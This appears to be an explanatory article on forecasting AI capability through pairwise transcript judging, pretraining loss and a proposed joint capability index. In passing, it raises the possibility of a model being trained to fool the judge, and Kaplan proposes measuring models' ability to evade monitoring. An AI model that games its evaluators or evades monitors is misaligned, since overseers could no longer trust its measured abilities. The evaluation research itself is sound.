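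The table gives the mean squared error for 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026. The baseline assigns every new model the average ability of the models from the previous half-year.

| Field | Baseline | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cyber | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

The typical miss, found by taking square roots, fell from 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. The gain was statistically significant only in coding and cyber tasks. Scoring transcripts one at a time did much worse, with an overall error of 1.01, and so did simple features such as length, with an error of 0.86. This suggests the judge's assessments reflected more than wordiness.

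However, the baseline is easy to beat because it assumes no progress. A forecaster would normally extend the trend, and the study's ability estimates suggest how well that would have worked. Average coding ability rose by about 1.2 units from the first half of 2025 to the second. Adding the same gain again predicts the ability of the early-2026 models with a mean squared error of about 0.14, and the same calculation for cyber tasks gives 0.13. These figures aren't strictly comparable with those in the table, which covers two half-years and measures ability only on the harder tasks. Still, when progress is steady, extending a simple trend may predict ability about as well as reading the transcripts.

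Transcripts would be most useful when progress isn't steady, but the method failed badly in that case. In early 2025, judges calibrated on models from before reasoning training rated the new reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low in mathematics. The judges' mean squared error was 6.20 for these models, against 0.24 for ordinary models released in the same months. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37. The trend calculation would also have been off for the reasoning models, by about 1.5 units on average. Over the longer record in science and mathematics, pairwise judging failed to beat even the no-progress baseline in four of ten periods.

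Another problem is that developers of the leading closed models usually hide the models' reasoning. Removing the reasoning raised the judge's error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.20 to 0.75 in cyber tasks. Without it, the judge still beat the baseline on all six closed models tested on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge's error also didn't grow noticeably as new models moved further beyond the old ones.

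The method needs older models with known abilities, so someone still has to run harder tasks occasionally to keep it calibrated. It might keep a saturated benchmark useful for another six months or so. Training a model to write neater solutions might fool the judge, but the study didn't test this.

### Pretraining loss

A different approach is to stop counting successes and track *pretraining loss*, the measure of prediction error mentioned earlier. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and we look up the probability it gave to the fourth. Doing this for every token in a sample gives

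loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p_i)

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Perplexity* is exp(loss), so log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should adopt perplexity as a shared measure, because most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, measured on its private code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to geometric average probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

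Loss has no 100% ceiling, and every token adds information, including the ones a model already predicts well. But loss can't fall below zero, and its real minimum is higher because nobody can predict code perfectly. A straight-line extrapolation must therefore eventually fail here too. If loss kept falling at the recent pace of 0.156 a year, a model at 0.76 would reach zero in under five years.

The choice of trend matters a great deal even before then. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to that range would take five or six months at the pace that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted to the period since February 2026, but roughly three to four years at the earlier pace of 0.022 a year. They had only 13 published models and left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit.

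### Where loss and task success come apart

Nobody knew in advance which skills would appear at which loss. The 0.76 mark for mathematics was identified afterward, so the window of 0.68 to 0.70 is a guess, based on few past cases, about how loss relates to skills.

Loss is only weakly linked to success at a task, partly because loss averages over all tokens, while success may depend on a few. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the model must get 20 of them right to succeed. If its chance of getting each one right rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of getting all 20 right rises from 12% to 36%, but its average loss on the solution falls by only about 0.001. A model could lower its loss far more by getting better at predicting variable names, without solving any more tasks.

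More importantly, pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan's reply to Pachocki compares loss with Anthropic's version of the ECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

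Loss alone does not capture most of what reasoning training achieved. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, yet scored 12 points lower on the index. Three Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

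Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress loss leaves out, using 19 openly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted the equation

ECI = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

which explained 90% of the variation between models. Loss and date together therefore track benchmark ability well. But among models with the same loss, the ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% of the pace of the best open models, with an interval of 35% to 75%. With so few models, and with loss and date probably moving together, the split is rough. Ivanov is also unsure whether it holds for the leading closed models.

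Loss per token depends on how a model divides text into tokens as well as on how well it predicts the text. If a new scheme uses 10% fewer tokens for the same text, a loss of 0.91 becomes 1.01 even if the model predicts the text equally well, which would cancel the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the chart's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

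Critics have also pointed out that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Ivanov found that losses on code, web text and other material correlated strongly, and that the choice of material hardly affected his result. This weakens the objection, at least for open models.

### Kaplan's alternative to a limit on loss

A measure that works for research can fail once companies have to stay under a limit on it. Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. oaoage summarises two objections to using it as a limit, besides its failure to capture gains from reinforcement learning. Developers could change their measured loss by adjusting the training mix or the format of the test. They would also shift effort towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more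 dangerous route. Ivanov mentions an extreme case in which a model never outputs the letter Z, so it has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

Companies can't compare their loss levels either, because each measures loss on its own private code. Only the slopes of their trends are comparable, and Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on that basis.

He proposes jointly tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that Kaplan also raised the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies.

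This combination would measure gains from reinforcement learning that loss doesn't, but it would again have a ceiling. A capability index built from benchmark scores needs tasks that the best models still fail. A test of evading monitors has the same limit, because once a model evades the monitor on every attempt, the test can't measure further improvement in the next model.
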